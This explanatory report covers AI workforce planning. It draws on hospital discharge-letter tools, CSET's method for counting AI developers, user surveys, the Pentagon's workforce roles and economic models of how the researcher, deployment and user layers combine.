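# Planning the AI workforce: the balance of researchers, deployment engineers and users

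## What researchers, engineers and users each contribute to AI

AI workforce planning means deciding how many people a country or an organisation needs for each kind of work with AI, and then training them, hiring them or paying outside suppliers to do the work. Researchers create new AI methods and models. Engineers and other specialists turn a model into a system that runs dependably in a bank, a factory or a hospital. Users, who far outnumber both groups, work with these systems in jobs that are mainly about something other than AI.

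A shortage in any one group can hold back the others. A country with famous laboratories may see little benefit in its ordinary workplaces, and an employer can buy AI tools for the whole staff with little effect. Planners therefore care about the balance between the groups as well as their total size.

### A hospital's discharge letters

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary, a letter telling the family doctor what was wrong, what the hospital did and what should happen next. The facts are scattered through admission notes, ward-round notes, operation notes and test results. April Liang, a hospital doctor, estimates in Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) that each summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft one in seconds. Chelsea and Westminster,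 a London hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS), has used a drafting tool since August 2025, according to Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* (2026), and the NHS plans to offer it nationally.

The hospital did not develop its own model. Claude and ChatGPT write the drafts, an NHS England official said at a demonstration covered in EMJ's *Health + AI Tech Show*. The models are already trained and do not learn from patient data, according to the minutes of NHS England's *Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026), a panel of doctors' bodies, patient groups and regulators. The researchers who made the tool possible work for American companies, and the hospital did not need to employ any of them.

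A general model has to be adapted before it works as a drafting tool. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* (Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes this work at Imperial College Healthcare, a neighbouring group of five hospitals. Technical staff watched junior doctors write letters and noted which documents the doctors opened and in what order. The data scientists and four of the doctors then wrote the model's instructions together. Many of the problems had little to do with AI research. Some patients' notes were too long for the model, so the team added a step that split them up and removed repetition. The standard content filter blocked some requests because it classed their language as violent, so the team had to reconfigure it.

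The doctors refused to sign 20 of the first 43 drafts. After a round of changes they refused 7 of 39, but by then they could also answer "yes, with minor changes", so the comparison overstates the improvement. In a final test on nine cases the team had held back, the doctors would have signed eight, five of them only after small edits. Nine cases is a very small sample, but the model was the same throughout, so any improvement came from the work around it.

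Larger tests have had similar results. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a comparison of 1,294 letters from five London sites, about half written by clinicians and half by a model. Reviewers were 22.2 percentage points more likely to accept the AI drafts with minor or no edits than the clinicians' letters. They saw a notable potential for harm from missing or wrong information in 26.2% of the AI drafts, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' letters. However, the reviewers were reading old records at leisure, in very different conditions from those on a busy ward.

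Getting a good draft onto the ward requires connecting the model to patient records, which NHS organisations keep in different systems and formats (Powell, 2026, *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, House of Commons Library). The London tool runs on the Federated Data Platform, software from a consortium led by the American company Palantir. The platform sits on top of a hospital's existing datasets and gives staff a single view of them. Developers also needed approval to work with real records. While they waited, another NHS England team wrote notes for fictional patients, with typing errors, medical abbreviations and contradictory diagnoses (NHS England, *Synthetic Clinical Notes*).

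Other specialists are responsible for challenging the tool. At the July 2025 meeting of NHS England's *FDP Data Governance Group* (2025), experts in clinical safety, data protection and patient confidentiality reviewed the tool's paperwork and sent it back for more detail on the type of AI, how humans would review its output, and consultation with patients and family doctors. NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Assisted Discharge Summary (AI Assisted DSUM) FDP product privacy notice* sets out who is responsible for what. The hospital trust controls the data, Palantir processes it on the trust's instructions, and the clinician finalises the letter. NHS England is the manufacturer of the tool, which is legally a medical device.

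Duke University's health system in North Carolina has published an unusually full account of security and testing in *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The paper follows Scout, a tool that answers questions about a patient's record and drafts documents from it. Security staff spent January to April 2026 trying to break it. They could not make it leak one patient's data into answers about another, but they found that an early standalone version relied on the main records system to check who may see which record, and that the activity logs needed to be independently verifiable.

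While testing a discharge-letter task in April 2026, clinicians noticed that the model sometimes misread written descriptions of drug doses and added them up wrongly. The security staff would probably have missed this, because the results looked plausible and only people who knew the conventions of clinical notes could spot the error. The Duke team changed the instructions so that the tool copies medication details word for word and never calculates a dose, and later applied the rule to every user. No faulty letter reached a patient's chart. The London designers were more cautious from the start, and doctors there write the section on medication changes themselves.

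Staff then need training and new procedures. Chelsea and Westminster has a practice version of its tool with fictional patients. Duke required people to finish a course of about 11 minutes before it gave them system-wide access, and 1,768 people began using Scout in the 29 days after launch. The doctor's task also changes from writing a letter to checking one, which may feel like a bigger time saving than it is. In a ten-week trial at Stanford, the 11 participating doctors thought they were saving more than ten minutes a letter, but computer logs showed a saving of three minutes at most. The doctors also reported less burnout, which a hospital might reasonably value more than the three minutes. The London team reports time savings of 30–40%, but that is the developers' own figure.

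Someone has to keep monitoring the tool once it is in use. The London team audits letters after patients have gone home. A representative of the National Data Guardian, England's watchdog for patient confidentiality, warned NHS England that doctors might check the drafts less carefully as they grew used to them. The programme's response was to sample letters over time and to add controls where review times or editing habits look unsafe. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of GPs still want more evidence of safety before a national rollout, and the college wants that evidence to come from an independent evaluation.

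All this takes time. The privacy notice dates from August 2024, and Chelsea and Westminster began using the tool a year later. In April 2026 it was live at two London trusts, but NHS England still described it in that month's minutes as short of the pilot stage, which is a limited trial. Duke, by contrast, has reached production, the routine use of a system in real work.

### Three layers and the infrastructure beneath them

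The hospital's experience gives a way to sort the people involved. The research layer is the people who create new AI methods and models, here the staff of the model companies. The deployment layer is the engineers and specialists who build, connect, test, secure and maintain AI systems in real use. Many of them write no code. The doctors who graded drafts at Imperial, the data protection staff who sent the paperwork back and the auditors who read letters after discharge were all doing deployment work, and a plan that counts only programmers will leave them out.

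The user layer covers people who use AI in other jobs, from occasional users to experts who redesign their own work around it. It can be very large. *NHS Deploys Microsoft AI to Cut Administrative Burden* (Potter, 2026) reports that more than 500,000 NHS staff will get Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

Other authorities divide the workforce in similar ways. The Government of Singapore's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023) divides people into creators, practitioners and users. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates those who build AI systems (under 1% of American employment) from those who adopt AI tools in other roles. CSET's builders include people who train models and people who deploy them, so the category covers both the research and deployment layers.

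All three layers depend on infrastructure, meaning the data, software systems, computing power, networks, electricity and support staff that AI tools need to work. It is easy to overlook until it runs short or has to be paid for. At Duke, searching a patient's whole history had a median cost of $1.51, against 13 cents for the last 30 days. Doctors chose the whole history so often that the team removed the shortcut for it, though they could still search everything by typing in the dates.

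The boundaries between the layers are loose. A doctor who writes an instruction for Scout and tests it on real cases, for example, is working in both the user layer and the deployment layer. Users can save their instructions and reuse them with other patients. By August 2026 they had saved 752, of which only two had been approved for the whole health system. An author who keeps an instruction for personal use only has to check each result. Before an author can share one with a group of about six to twenty colleagues, the local team must evaluate at least 30 runs and send the results to Duke's central innovation team.

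An organisation can also buy all or most of a layer. The university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, gets its drafting tool from Epic, which supplies its records system. Epic chooses the model and keeps the instructions secret, and the hospital can change neither. The hospital still had to find out how good the tool was. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians 292 pairs of letters without telling them which were AI-generated. Overall quality scores did not differ, but both reviewers trusted the doctor's letter in 95.5% of cases and the AI's in 85.3%. That gap matters to a hospital deciding how much checking to require, and a vendor's sales material is unlikely to report it.

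Stanford's researchers built their own tool because nothing comparable existed. They kept it in use for some months after the trial, then switched it off in April 2026 ahead of a similar product from the hospital's records supplier. They now plan a system for evaluating suppliers' tools. Buying the product reduced the need for people who can build such a tool, but Stanford still needed people who can evaluate one.

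### Diffusion and what it costs

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy or organisation after its first use. A drafting tool first used in one London hospital would diffuse if hospitals across England adopted it. The obstacles are often mundane. When the chair of the NHS England panel asked why some trusts had been slow to take up the data platform, an official cited competing projects, such as new records systems, and local software that already did part of the job.

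A general-purpose technology is one that keeps improving, has uses across most of the economy and prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and AI looks like another because the same models can draft discharge letters, contracts and computer code. Adapting such a technology to local work takes skilled people in nearly every industry, and a handful of laboratories cannot supply them.

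Complementary investments are the spending on data, training, software and reorganised work that a technology needs before it produces a return. Most of the hospital example concerns these investments. Duke's estimated charges for the models over 11 months were about $131,000 for some 80,000 tasks, excluding the security review, the clinicians' testing, the training course and the support staff. An organisation that budgets only for the model omits most of the work, much of which comes before the benefits.

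### Two ways to get the balance wrong

One common imbalance is research without deployment skill. A government or company pays for researchers and gets papers, patents and promising prototypes, but few reach daily use. A hospital might have a prototype as good as Imperial's but nobody whose job is to connect it to live records, take it through the safety review and help staff when it fails. Hiring another researcher would improve the prototype, but the ward still couldn't use it.

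The opposite mistake is to hand out tools without the systems to support them. Everyone gets a licence, but the records sit in separate systems, nobody has explained what the tool gets wrong, and no procedure sets out who checks its output. Some staff stop using the tool, and others turn to AI that their organisation doesn't oversee. A representative of the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, told the NHS England panel that clinicians using AI outside a governed NHS environment posed a greater risk than the drafting tool did. The number of licences doesn't show whether the NHS's half-million Copilot users lack this support.

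For governments, the first concern is money, because research grants and bulk software purchases achieve little if the shortage lies elsewhere. National productivity also depends on thousands of ordinary workplaces, where most deployment and use happens. Safety is a concern too, since at Duke the protection against a wrong dose was a clinician with the time and knowledge to notice it.

The London tool also depends on foreign suppliers, since it uses American models and an American-led data platform. Powell reports that NHS England must tell the Palantir consortium by December 2026 if it will not extend the contract beyond March 2027. Critics worry that switching would be difficult, while NHS England and Palantir say the contract has safeguards against this. A state with its own capable deployment staff can better test that assurance, and switch suppliers if it proves wrong, even if the state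 never trains a model.

Employers face the same choice on a smaller scale. A hospital with money for one more post could hire a machine-learning researcher, an engineer who understands its records system, or a nurse who would spend two days a week training colleagues and collecting their complaints. The hospitals described here rent or buy their models, so they would usually find the researcher hardest to justify.

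## Counting the people in each layer

A workforce plan starts with a count of the people who already do each kind of work, and that count depends heavily on the definition used. The United States has nearly 28 million AI workers under the definition CSET used until recently, but about 519,000 under the one it adopted in 2026.

In an April 2026 article explaining the change, CSET argued that common ways of counting mix together three labour markets: people who build AI systems, people who use AI tools in other jobs, and people whose tasks AI could change. People in the last group may have no AI skills. For example, a typist may never have used the speech-recognition software that could do their work, and belongs in a forecast of job losses rather than a count of AI staff.

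The 28 million figure comes from counting by occupation, which treats everyone in selected official job categories as an AI worker. This includes many people who do no AI work and leaves out those who do it under another job title. Most recent studies count by skills instead. They search job adverts for a long list of AI terms and count any advert that contains at least one.

Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that only 52% of the American adverts that mentioned AI between July 2024 and June 2025 concerned building AI tools or using them directly. Another 14% mentioned AI because the employer used it in recruitment, and about a quarter gave no clear context. Healthcare employers mostly fell into the recruitment group, so counting every advert that mentions AI could overstate how many AI workers they are seeking.

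### How CSET counts AI developers

CSET now counts "AI development jobs", which it defines as roles that require specialised AI knowledge, skills or abilities and contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. Technical development covers designing, training, adjusting, scaling up and deploying models, and writing the software around them.

To apply the definition, CSET's experts judge whether each job contributes directly to building an AI system and whether it requires technical AI skills. They answer each question with yes, maybe or no. They count every job that clearly contributes, whatever skills it requires, and count a job that may contribute only if it clearly requires AI skills. They exclude all other jobs. A project manager on a technical AI team therefore counts, but a cloud database administrator does not. This test is looser than the written definition, which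 seems to require both conditions.

Nobody can read hundreds of millions of adverts, so CSET trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The work went in stages:

1. The team drew 56,000 American adverts from the data company Lightcast. Some came from a random sample of all adverts and some from a sample of those mentioning AI or machine learning, because a purely random sample would have contained very few relevant jobs.
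2. Experts read 1,023 of them, paying most attention to the listed duties, and marked 230 as AI development jobs.
3. The team wrote more than 60 rough sorting rules. Some looked for phrases such as "build machine learning pipelines". Others put a question to a language model, for example whether a business analyst helps to develop an AI product or only builds dashboards.
4. Software compared where the rules agreed and disagreed, and gave each of 50,000 adverts a provisional label. The team used these labels to train the classifier.
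5. The experts labelled another 108 adverts by hand as a test.

In the test, 45 of the 108 adverts were for AI development jobs, and the classifier found 43 of them. It also flagged seven adverts that were for other kinds of work, so 86% of its flags were correct.

That 86% does not apply to the national total. AI development jobs made up 42% of the test adverts but less than 1% of the labour market, and when the jobs are so rare, even occasional errors can make up a large share of the adverts flagged. CSET ran the classifier on 484.6 million adverts from January 2010 to February 2026, and it flagged about 1.6 million. If it wrongly flagged one advert in a thousand, that would be about 480,000 adverts, nearly a third of those it flagged. The true error rate may be much lower, since adverts for jobs such as lorry driving are easy to rule out. A planner could check the figure before relying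 on it by reading a few hundred of the flagged adverts.

For 2025 alone, the classifier found 331,445 AI development adverts, about 0.8% of all adverts that year. But adverts are a loose measure of hiring. Some employers advertise positions they don't intend to fill, others copy old templates, and many jobs go to people who never saw an advert.

CSET uses job adverts to estimate the number of AI developers. For each occupation, it calculates the share of adverts that are for AI development jobs and multiplies that share by the number of people in the occupation, which it estimates from Lightcast's collection of online career profiles. It then adds up the results. For example, 52% of adverts for data scientists between 2010 and 2026 were for AI development jobs, so a region with 1,000 data scientists would have 520 AI developers among them. Across all occupations, the method gives about 519,000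 people in March 2026, or 0.3% of American employment.

The employment estimate's weak point is its assumption that current staff resemble the people the adverts seek. CSET says that nobody has tested this directly for AI roles, though studies of other skills lend it some support. The adverts will overstate how many longer-serving staff do AI work if companies have only recently started to advertise for it, and they will miss existing staff whom companies retrain. CSET also found that managers, such as vice presidents of engineering, make up a larger part of the employment estimate than of the adverts. CSET suggests that this might reflect a gap between the staff companies have and the staff they want, or it may be that senior people change jobs less often.

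Even so, the new count is far more useful to a planner than the old one, because a government that believed it had 28 million AI workers would see no shortage anywhere. Regional planners can also get local figures from PATHWISE, an online map. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updates to PATHWISE, our emerging technology talent tracking tool* describes the latest version, which covers January 2025 to April 2026.

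### Separating researchers from deployment staff

Because CSET's figure covers both the research and deployment layers, a planner who wants to know the balance between them has to split it.

Job titles are a poor guide to the work people do. Even CSET's broader category included only 66% of adverts for general AI engineers, compared with 94% of those for machine learning engineers. One advert for a machine learning engineer asked for someone to write mapping software that used sensor data, which is ordinary software development.

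A better test is what the job produces. A job belongs in the research layer if its main product is a method or model that is new to the field, and in the deployment layer if that product is a working system for a particular workplace. A bank employee who uses standard methods to train a fraud detector on the bank's own records has made a new model in a narrow sense, but the work is deployment because it applies known methods. Some jobs will be hard to place, so it helps to have two people sort them separately and to record how often they disagree.

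An organisation can classify its posts one by one, and a country can classify a random sample. Suppose two readers sort 400 randomly chosen AI development jobs and put 80 of them, or 20%, in the research layer. The margin of error would be about four percentage points either way. Applied to CSET's total of 519,000 people, this would mean roughly 83,000 to 125,000 researchers, with the rest in deployment. The 20% is invented and the range ignores the errors in CSET's total, but a range like this would be precise enough for most spending decisions.

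The deployment figure then needs to be raised, because CSET leaves out many people a working system needs. Its experts excluded a job teaching AI development to clients, for instance, and would probably exclude the doctors and data protection staff who worked on the hospital tools. No national statistic covers this group well. An employer can find them by listing everyone who had to approve, test, explain or repair one AI system already in use.

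Many of these people do AI work for only part of the week, so an inventory should record their hours as well as the number of people. A doctor who spends half a day a week evaluating drafts is one person but a tenth of a full-time post. Counting only people would make a hospital with ten such doctors look as well staffed as one with ten full-time evaluators. The cloud database administrator whom CSET leaves out usually supports all of an organisation's systems, so fits better under infrastructure.

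### Counting users

The number of AI users depends on the question asked, and different figures can support opposite conclusions about how far adoption has progressed. In its 2026 update to the national AI strategy, the Singapore government reports that three quarters of the country's workers use AI. In the same paragraph, it reports that 14.5% of small and medium-sized firms and 62.5% of larger ones had adopted AI in 2024.

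Part of the gap arises because a survey of businesses gives a shop with five staff the same weight as any other small firm, while most of a country's workers may be in a few big employers. But this cannot explain the whole gap. Even if every employee of every adopting firm used AI, the share of workers using it would be no higher than 62.5%, unless the adopters were much bigger than other firms in their size group. The timing of the surveys could account for some of the rest, as could the public sector, which a business survey may leave out. The most likely remaining explanation is that many people use AI at firms that have not adopted it, often through a free chatbot that their manager doesn't know about.

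Business adoption is also rising fast. Adoption among Singapore's smaller firms more than tripled in a year, from 4.2% in 2023, while adoption among larger firms rose from 44.0%. If an inventory combines a firm survey from one year with a worker survey from the next, part of the gap between them will reflect growth. The same care applies to American figures, since the Census Bureau surveys businesses while pollsters such as Gallup survey workers.

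Planners can use the share of firms in surveys to see how many employers have taken responsibility for AI, and so how many might need deployment staff. The share of workers shows how many people need to know what the tools get wrong. A large gap between the two shares suggests that a lot of AI use happens without the checks described in the hospital example.

Neither number measures how deeply people use AI. Singapore's civil service has better data on this because it runs its own tools. More than 80% of public officers have tried Pair, its AI assistant, and over 73,000 use it each month. Officers have also built more than 7,700 custom versions of Pair for their agencies' work, and over 31,000 small assistants on a separate platform called AIBots. The monthly figure is the best measure of habit. The custom tools are evidence that some officers have adapted AI to their own work, but not of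 how many, since one enthusiast can build dozens. Duke's experience with saved instructions also suggests that few of these tools will spread beyond the person who wrote them.

A plan also needs to tell occasional users from experts who have redesigned their own jobs. Singapore's strategy has a name for the experts: "AI bilingual" workers, who know their own field deeply and enough about AI to change how the work is done. A staff survey can separate the groups with a few plain questions:

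- Did you use AI for your job in the past week?
- For which task?
- Did your employer provide the tool?
- Has the way you do the task changed, or do you do the same thing faster?

Respondents should give an example with their answer to the last question, since people tend to overrate their own progress. The survey should be anonymous, or staff who use unapproved tools will deny it. Computer logs are a useful check on the use of approved tools but miss the use of private ones.

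### The Pentagon's unfinished count

In 2020 the US Department of Defense (DoD) sorted its whole workforce, military and civilian, into six groups by what each would need to learn: Lead AI, Drive AI, Create AI, Embed AI, Facilitate AI and Employ AI. It did not attach these categories to its staff records. Lead AI was for senior leaders. Create AI contained both researchers and engineers, much as CSET's definition does, but the planners treated researchers as a separate specialism within it. This let them exclude researchers from the new training money, on the grounds that the department already educated and funded them well. They also decided to delay training technicians until the computing systems they would use were ready, and end users until there were tools for them.

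The department could make these sensible decisions about balance without an exact count. But nobody could look up how many people each of the six groups contained, because the groups existed only to plan training and the strategy ruled out adding them to civilian personnel systems.

DoD then wrote five AI work roles, which are closer to job descriptions, and in 2022 added them to what is now the DoD CIO's *Cyber Workforce Framework*, a catalogue of 74 technical roles. The AI and machine learning specialist designs and modifies AI tools. According to DoD's descriptions, other specialists test systems, assess their risks and ethics, or support the people who use them, and an AI innovation leader sets the organisation's plans and policy. AFCEA (2026), a defence technology association, published a list in April that keeps data jobs such as data architect as separate roles. The five roles describe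 deployment well, since testing, risk and user support each have a role, but they include no separate role for researchers and don't cover ordinary users.

Each role has a three-digit code. Once DoD has put the codes into its personnel records, it can count the people in each role and the posts that need them. It had not done this by December 2023, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO found that DoD had not made anyone responsible for the remaining steps or set a timetable for them. DoD could not say who was in its AI workforce or which posts needed AI skills, so it could not forecast how many people it would need.

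In 2021 the department's AI centre interviewed staff from 16 defence organisations, and 11 gave the lack of a definition as a reason for not having started an AI workforce strategy. The Air Force created special codes for enlisted personnel with AI experience, while managers at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency ran word searches on staff records. Neither method could produce a total for the whole department.

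The AI centre also surveyed civilians who said they did AI work, and 93 replied. About a quarter were operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve decisions such as how to route supplies. There were fewer computer scientists, about as many as meteorologists. The sample was too small and self-selected to generalise from, but a search for computer scientists would have missed most of the respondents.

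DoD officials told GAO they were waiting for the Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal job categories. That office had decided not to create an AI occupation because AI work was spread over so many existing ones. It was writing guidance instead. GAO's auditors thought the department could take its own steps in the meantime.

Progress since then has been slow. In August 2024 the department promised to code the roles by September 2026 and to finish identifying the workforce by March 2027, and said it would need more money. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further update. The recommendations were still open in May 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog summary of GAO's latest audit. That audit, *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.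 By then the department had counted 378 uses of AI across its organisations, which shows that AI projects are easier to list than the people who work on them.

While the department worked on its definition, its civilian staff fell from 778,188 in December 2024 to 695,248 in January 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026), so even a perfect count from 2024 would now be out of date. Counts of approved posts can also be misleading. The office responsible for safe and lawful use of AI had approval for ten staff, but only three of the posts were filled in February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*).

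### An inventory to fill in

A first inventory can be rough, as long as it is dated and separates filled posts from vacancies. It should also list outside suppliers in their own column, so that a hospital renting its model does not look short of researchers. The first two columns of numbers are in full-time equivalents for research, deployment and infrastructure. Users are counted in people, and vacancies do not apply to them. The last column gives the most likely source of error in each row.

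| Group | In post now | Vacant posts | Bought from suppliers | Check for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research: create new methods and models | | | | Engineers with "scientist" in their title |
| Deployment: build, connect and maintain systems | | | | AI work under other job titles |
| Deployment: test, secure, approve and audit | | | | Part-time work by doctors, lawyers and other experts |
| Deployment: train and support users | | | | Informal helpers whom no record shows |
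| Users: occasional | | n/a | n/a | Licences counted as users |
| Users: weekly or more often | | n/a | n/a | Private use of unapproved tools |
| Users: have redesigned their own work | | n/a | n/a | Claims without an example |
| Infrastructure: data, network and IT support staff | | | | Staff already counted under deployment |

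## Finding the layer that limits results

An inventory shows how many people work in each layer, but not which layer needs more. That depends on how the layers combine to produce results, and above all on whether a surplus in one can make up for a shortage in another.

### The strict case

Suppose that people in one layer can't do the work of another. An AI system comes into daily use only if somebody has a working prototype, engineers put it into production and users take it up. The number of new systems in use each year is then the smallest of three numbers: the prototypes available, the prototypes engineers can put into production, and the systems users can absorb. The layer with the smallest number is the limiting layer, and adding people to the others won't increase the number of new systems in use.

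In an invented example, an organisation has 60 technical staff to divide between research and engineering. A researcher produces 1.5 prototypes a year. An engineer puts only half a prototype a year into production, because connecting, testing and securing a system takes longer than getting a demonstration to work. Users can adopt 25 new systems a year.

| Staff | Prototypes available | Engineers can deploy | Users can absorb | New systems in use |
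|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 researchers, 20 engineers | 60 | 10 | 25 | 10 |
| 15 researchers, 45 engineers | 22.5 | 22.5 | 25 | 22.5 |
| 4 researchers, 50 engineers, 6 staff free, plus 20 prototypes from outside | 26 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

With 40 researchers, 50 of the 60 prototypes go unused. Ten more researchers would add 15 unused prototypes, while one more engineer would add half a working system. Moving 25 people from research to engineering more than doubles the number of working systems without hiring. No other split of the 60 staff does better, because the researchers then make exactly as many prototypes as the engineers can deploy.

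If the organisation can get 20 prototypes from outside, it needs only five of its own, which takes three or four researchers. Fifty engineers can deploy all 25, which is as many as users can absorb. About six staff are then free to train users, but training alone wouldn't raise output because the engineers are also working at full capacity. If each trainer helped users absorb one more system a year, the best plan would be two trainers, 53 engineers and five researchers, for 26.5 systems. The outside prototypes wouldn't help the organisation with 40 researchers, which already has more prototypes than it can deploy.

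The example leaves out maintenance. If each live system took up a tenth of an engineer's time, the 45 engineers in the second row would have about 100 systems to maintain by the end of the fifth year. Maintenance would then occupy ten engineers, and the rest would deploy only about 17 new systems in the sixth year. A mix that starts balanced can therefore run short of engineers later, unless AI takes over some of their work. Infrastructure may also be the limit, and it enters the calculation as a fourth number, such as how many systems the organisation's data and computers can support.

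### When the layers can cover for each other

Real layers are less rigid than this. Researchers sometimes help with deployment, and doctors at Duke write and save their own instructions. Economists describe this kind of partial substitution with the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = (a·P^η + b·D^η + c·U^η)^(1/η)

Y is output. P, D and U are the capacities from the table: prototypes available, systems engineers can deploy and systems users can absorb. The weights a, b and c add up to one. The substitution parameter η (eta) sets how far a surplus in one layer can replace capacity in another.

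Economists usually convert η into an elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − η). If the elasticity is 0.3 and engineers' pay rises by 10% relative to researchers' pay, a cost-conscious employer cuts the ratio of engineers to researchers by only about 3%, because researchers are a poor replacement for engineers.

The economist Charles Jones explains in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (2010) that the formula is a family of averages. When η is 1, it gives the ordinary average of the three capacities. As η falls, the smallest capacity counts for more, and in the limit output equals the smallest capacity, which is the strict case. The next table applies the formula to the invented organisation, with equal weights and no outside prototypes.

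| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 40 researchers, 20 engineers | Output with 15 researchers, 45 engineers | Best split of the 60 staff, and its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict case) | 10 | 22.5 | 15 and 45: 22.5 |
| 0.3 | 15.2 | 23.2 | 19 and 41: 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 19.1 | 23.3 | 22 and 38: 24.4 |
| 1 | 24.7 | 23.3 | 30 and 30: 25.6 |

Too many researchers reduces output by more than half in the strict case, about a third at an elasticity of 0.3 and under a fifth at 0.5. Above roughly 0.8, the research-heavy mix produces more, because a researcher in this example makes three times as many prototypes as an engineer can deploy. Small errors in the mix lose little output at any of these elasticities. At 0.3, for instance, the organisation with 15 researchers is four short of the best number and loses only about 3% of its output. Planners therefore need to know which layer is short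 more than they need an exact target.

The right elasticity for an AI workforce is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use 0.3 for the tasks that make up production in American industries. Studies of how easily machines replace workers mostly give figures between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for tasks should be no higher. Researchers and engineers may be easier to substitute for each other than 0.3 implies, since both write code and many have similar training. Neither can easily stand in for users, such as hospital doctors who have no time to learn a new tool.

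Jones and Tonetti also point out that payments for computing fell from about 4.3% of American business income around 2000 to 3.0%, although computers became vastly more powerful. An elasticity below one would produce this result, because an input loses value as it becomes plentiful while the inputs it works with stay scarce. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive.

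However, in the earlier paper, Jones found that such weak links often had smaller effects than one might expect, because firms find substitutes. An organisation has less reason to worry about its mix if its researchers can configure a records system, or if its supplier can send three engineers next month.

### Quality as well as numbers

The formula treats two engineers as twice as good as one, which is wrong for some kinds of work. Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) models production as a set of tasks in which a single mistake can ruin the product. The O-rings in the title are the rubber seals that failed on the space shuttle Challenger.

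Kremer gives each task a quality between 0 and 1, the average share of the product's full value that survives the task, and multiplies these qualities together. Suppose a drafting tool depends on five tasks: connecting it to the records, writing its instructions, testing it, securing it and training its users. If each has a quality of 0.9, the tool delivers 59% of its potential value. If testing falls to 0.45, the tool delivers 30%, and perfecting the other four tasks would raise that only to 45%. Improving testing by 0.1 would then add twice as much value as improving any other task by 0.1.

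In this model, more people can't make up for poor work. Kremer gives the examples of chefs and quarterbacks, where two mediocre ones can't replace a good one. An organisation with a full deployment team can therefore still be limited by deployment if nobody on the team knows how to test a clinical tool.

When work passes through stages, the order of the tasks also matters, because a mistake near the end wastes all the earlier work. In Kremer's model, the most reliable people therefore work on the last stages. Rembrandt let assistants prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure, then painted the face and hands himself. AI projects often leave the final checks to whoever has time.

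The model probably makes AI systems look more fragile than they are. Kremer assumes that mistakes in different tasks are independent and that nobody corrects them afterwards, but testing is meant to catch other people's mistakes, as the clinicians at Duke did with the drug doses. Kremer's theory also doesn't fit what Garett Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, calls "foolproof" jobs, in which two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. Writing first drafts of routine emails is close to foolproof, but writing discharge letters is not, so a hospital has more reason to worry about a weak task than an office that uses AI mainly for correspondence does.

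Kremer's theory implies that organisations weak in several tasks at once may find it hard to improve. A good engineer adds most where colleagues are also good, so organisations with strong teams can afford to pay the most for the next recruit. A hospital with disordered records may struggle to hire the person who could sort them out. Even if it succeeds, fixing the records achieves little while other tasks are still done poorly. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb reach a related result for machines. When the qualities of tasks multiply, automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so a firm may have to automate several together.

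### Borrowing research, buying deployment

The invented organisation did best when it took most of its prototypes from outside. That result depends on a common argument for spending less on research, which is that a country or employer can borrow research from others but has to do its own deployment.

Much of the argument is right. Researchers publish their methods, and several companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long these models took to match proprietary models' earlier scores. In early December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its index of overall capability. The gap is wider in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Barry puts it at six to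 seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

These delays are short compared with the time deployment takes. The London hospital began using its drafting tool a year after NHS England wrote the privacy notice, so using a model four months older would have made little difference. An employer that rents a proprietary model, as that hospital does, can avoid even this delay.

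Research is also unusual because the best result anywhere can serve everyone. In Charles Jones's formula, this is the opposite extreme, where η is very large and output equals the largest input instead of the smallest. If a country's hospitals can use the best model from abroad, a domestic model that ranks fifth adds little to what they can do.

Knowing how to make something is of little use without the rest of the production process. In Jones's example, the owner of a sock factory can get the instruction manual, but it helps little if import rules keep out the knitting machines, spare parts are hard to find, the electricity keeps failing or nobody knows who will buy the socks. An AI model is like the manual. Imperial's team could not have learned from any published paper how its own doctors used their notes. The history of earlier technologies also suggests that engineers who adapted inventions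 often mattered more than the inventors.

Some research can't be borrowed because nobody elsewhere has a reason to do it. Te reo Māori, the indigenous language of New Zealand, has almost no commercial market, so a broadcaster in the far north of the country has been building its own speech models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes the project. It also reports that none of 16 notable open-weight model releases included the full recipe for the training data. A borrower can run and adjust such a model but would struggle to rebuild it or find out why it fails in a particular language.

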